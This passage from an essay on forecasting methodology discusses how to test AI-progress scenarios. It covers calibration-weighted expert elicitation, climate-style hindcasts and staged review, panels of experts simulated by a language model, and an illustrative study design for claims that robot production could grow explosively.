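| | Well-calibrated expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
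| Sum | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| Sum × 2N | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half an answer to fall into some bins. An expert whose ranges caught all ten answers, five on each side of the middle value, would score only 0.55, because the ranges may be slightly too wide. More questions make the test stricter. With 20 questions and the same share of answers in each bin, the scores would be 0.62 and about 0.000001.

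An expert who gives enormous ranges could be well calibrated but useless. The method therefore weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Even if the overconfident expert in the example were twice as informative, the well-calibrated one would still have about 230 times as much weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities. In each study, they calculated the experts' weights from 80% of the test questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference,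 the chance of a result this lopsided would be about one in five million. The gain came from narrower ranges, while calibration on the held-out questions was worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

Asking experts for ranges also improved their single best estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while combining their whole distributions gave a median close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging best guesses typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance-weighted combinations did. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction, because 1/1.65 is 0.61. Combining whole distributions with equal weights reduced errors by 32%, so most of the improvement came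 from asking for ranges and combining the whole distributions, which any scenario project could do without weighting experts by performance.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, acknowledge that some researchers in the field don't consider the method appropriate, and that it assumes performance on test questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. Cooke and colleagues addressed part of this concern by testing whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times and found that the real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than luck could explain. This establishes that some experts are better at test questions, but not that they will also be better at questions of a different kind.

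The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven experts' weights ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which 13 of the 16 test questions the analyst used. The choice of scoring rule also matters, since *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) found that five rules behaved differently on the same kind of data. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, although they have published their data.

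The main difficulty for AI scenarios is choosing the test questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field about results due shortly after the elicitation, and treat questions about past results in a neighbouring field as a last resort. An engineer can predict next quarter's shipments of industrial robots, but there will be no results by then about factories under a superintelligence. Hanea and Nane also cite a couple of studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. This matters because every link in the AI 2027 chain is a conditional probability.

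### Tests on the past and review in stages

Climate scientists often test a model with a hindcast. They start the model in the nineteenth century, feed in the greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions that actually occurred, and compare its temperatures with the historical record. Because modellers already know the answer and may have adjusted the model to fit it, old projections whose dates have passed are better evidence. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened next. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers had corrected for wrong guesses about emissions and other influences.

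Forecasters of AI could check whether a forecast was wrong because companies bought less computing power than expected or because the model misjudged what that computing power would achieve. AI 2027's predictions about computing power for 2025 were mostly on schedule, so errors in other parts of the forecast mainly explain why overall progress was slower than it predicted.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews its reports in stages. Experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. Review editors check that the authors have considered every comment, and the panel publishes the comments and replies. Its 2021 report on physical science received more than 78,000 comments. A similar public record for a scenario would show whether anyone had questioned the scenario's claims about factories and how the authors had responded.

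The comparison with climate science has limits. Climate models rest on physical laws that will still hold in 2100, while forecasts of AI research mostly extend trends that could change. Scientists can also test climate models under unusual conditions, using records of past eruptions and ice ages, but forecasters have no record of a period in which machines did all the research. Running a timelines model backwards, as titotal did with the one from AI 2027, is a useful check, but a model that passed it could still be wrong about an intelligence explosion.

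Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, an observation about the progress of computer chips that became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of imminent AGI could attract investment that brings AGI closer, or alarm governments into delaying it. Climate forecasts can affect emissions too, but the physics behind them, such as how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, stays the same.

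Speed is also a problem, because a full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, while in the race ending of AI 2027 nearly everyone dies about five years after the scenario's publication.

Hindcasts are better suited to claims about factories than to claims about superintelligence. American industry built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 95,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years. Economists could run a model like Binder's on the input-output tables for the American economy of 1939 and see whether it reproduces the wartime expansion. If it predicted that aircraft production could double every two months, it would probably be missing a constraint that wartime managers faced. Passing would show that the model handles factory conversion by human workers, which is the first stage of the robot economy in AI 2027.

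### Panels of simulated experts

All these procedures take specialists' time, but an AI model could simulate specialists almost for free. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single language model play five experts, including one on policy and one on infrastructure, discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. They instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but required them to agree on one answer to each question.

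The AI panel chose 15 factors, each with three possible states, and judged how strongly each state of one factor would help or hinder each state of another. This took 1,890 judgements (15 × 14 × 9), each with a confidence rating. A computer program then searched for consistent futures, in which every factor is in the state that the others favour most. This resembles the equilibrium test in scenario scrutiny, but with explicit scores. Few human panels would agree to make that many judgements, and an AI panel can repeat the exercise whenever an assumption changes. The transcripts from this panel run to more than 250,000 words.

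Five characters played by one model aren't five independent experts, however. If n experts' errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. At a correlation of 0.9, which is a guess for illustration, five experts are worth about 1.1. Ross and Ross mention the alternative of using several different models, which might reduce the correlation, but those models would have learned from much of the same text.

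Ross and Ross call their full transcripts a "Glass Box" validation standard. Readers can use the transcripts to trace how the panel reached an answer, which many human panels don't allow, but they can't tell from them whether the answer is right. Requiring the panel to agree is also a drawback for a subject like AI, where the range of defensible opinion is often the most important result. A SSHAC study would try to preserve that range.

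Cooke's test questions could fairly test simulated experts too. An analyst could ask them about figures published after the model's training ended, then weight their judgments by how well they answered. They might do well, but until someone has tested them, they are best used for preparation, such as listing possible obstacles and drafting test questions for human specialists. They will probably be weakest on facts that companies don't publish, such as how quickly a bearing supplier could expand, and scenarios often need specialists most for those facts.

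### An illustration with robots

The plan below shows how these procedures could work together to test one claim, that the world's stock of robots will double every few months. Nobody has carried out the plan, and its probabilities, ranges and costs are invented.

Like the studies Epoch AI proposes, this plan starts with a concrete definition of the claim and stated assumptions about the AI. The claim is that if AI can do every remote engineering job as well and as cheaply as people, the number of working general-purpose robots will then double at least once every four months for a year, growing at least eightfold from a starting stock of at least ten million. The minimum of ten million excludes early doublings that manufacturers could achieve by converting a few car plants. "Working" also needs a definition, such as at least 100 hours of paid use in the previous month, so that robots stored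 unused don't count.

*Assign each part to a field.* The project would recruit people who work with each input and test them on figures due soon.

| Part of the claim | Specialists | Possible test question |
|---|---|---|
| Motors, gearboxes and bearings | Engineers at component makers | Shipments of precision gearboxes next quarter |
| Factory construction | Production and construction engineers | Months from groundbreaking to first output at plants about to open |
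| Chips | Chip process engineers | Shipments of silicon wafers next quarter |
| Electricity | Power engineers | Generating capacity connected to the grid next quarter |
| Metals | Mining engineers and metallurgists | World output of refined copper next quarter |
| Robot reliability | Roboticists and test engineers | Failures in a factory trial that ends next month |

AI researchers would propose and defend estimates of how much AI could speed up each part. The specialists would challenge these estimates, and a separate team of evaluators would decide what to include. Peer reviewers would join before the first workshop.

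Each specialist would give 5%, 50% and 95% values for the shortest doubling time that their input could sustain, assuming the AI described in the definition. The project would have to combine these values carefully. If an AI researcher gives a 90% range of 2 to 4 months and a production engineer gives 18 to 30, averaging the endpoints produces a range of 10 to 17 months, which both consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and "rather severe" mistake. Combining the full distributions instead would produce two humps, one for each view.

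The evaluators would also have to judge how the parts depend on one another. If each of the six parts has an 80% chance of keeping up with four-month doubling and the chances are independent, the probability that all six keep up is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If one factor determines success in every part, such as whether AI is good at designing factories, the probability could be as high as 80%. Experts who disagree about the whole claim may agree about each part and disagree only about how the parts are related.

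The project would publish every specialist's ranges and reasons, including dissenting views, together with the reviewers' letter. Specialists could remain anonymous where necessary. If the evaluators rejected a view, they would explain why. Readers could then see whether the disagreement was between fields or within them.

*Early indicators.* A stock that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months. One that doubles every year grows 1.4-fold, and one that doubles every six years, as the world's robot stock most recently did, grows by 6%. Six months of reliable counts would easily distinguish these rates. Factory construction would give earlier warning. If the robot stock doubles every four months and a gearbox factory takes six months to build, its owner has to start building when the stock is about a third of what it will be when the factory opens. Without a surge in such projects,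 four-month doubling would be unlikely in the following six months, unless existing plants had a lot of spare capacity or engineers had found a way to build robots without gearboxes.

To make the forecasts scorable, each group would give a probability, before the counts arrive, that the stock will more than double in the next six months. Suppose the AI researchers say 60% and the engineers say 5%. If the stock does more than double, the result favours the AI researchers by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the engineers by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1. The project would cancel any question whose assumption about AI had not come true, so it would also need some questions with no such condition.

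Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators like these to trigger policy automatically, because people tend to dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. In this case, a subsidy for unused robots could raise the robot count without changing what factories can do. The indicators would be more useful for deciding when the specialists should meet again.

### Costs and limits

A level 3 study of this one claim might need six evaluators for 60 days each, five reviewers for 20 days each, 20 outside specialists for three days each and a half-time manager for a year. That is roughly 630 working days, or just under a million dollars at $1,500 a day. For a scenario with dozens of physical claims, studying every claim this way would be too expensive. A level 2 study, in which a small team contacts specialists one at a time, would be a sensible default. Fuller studies could be reserved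 for claims that strongly affect the conclusion and depend on knowledge the authors lack.

The time required may be a bigger problem. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues judged that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably exist during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A year-long study that began in early 2027 would report in 2028. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines most of their recommendations will not matter, but they still think building forecasting institutions that prove unnecessary would be a far smaller mistake than neglecting ones that turn out to be needed. Cooke and colleagues consider time a smaller obstacle to using the classical model than the shortage of analysts who can run it and explain it to decision-makers.

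Claims that follow directly from physical law, such as the waste-heat limit on dismantling Mercury, can be fully checked in advance. Specialists' estimates about present factories can be tested within months. Confidence in their estimates falls when they have to imagine factories designed by something much more capable than they are, because no test question covers such factories. A panel can consider only the obstacles and shortcuts its members think of, and it can't determine in advance what governments will choose to do.

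Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody could score the forecasts if it happened, and survival would be only weak evidence between them. If one panel gives extinction by 2035 a probability of 10% and another 1%, humanity's survival to that date would favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1.
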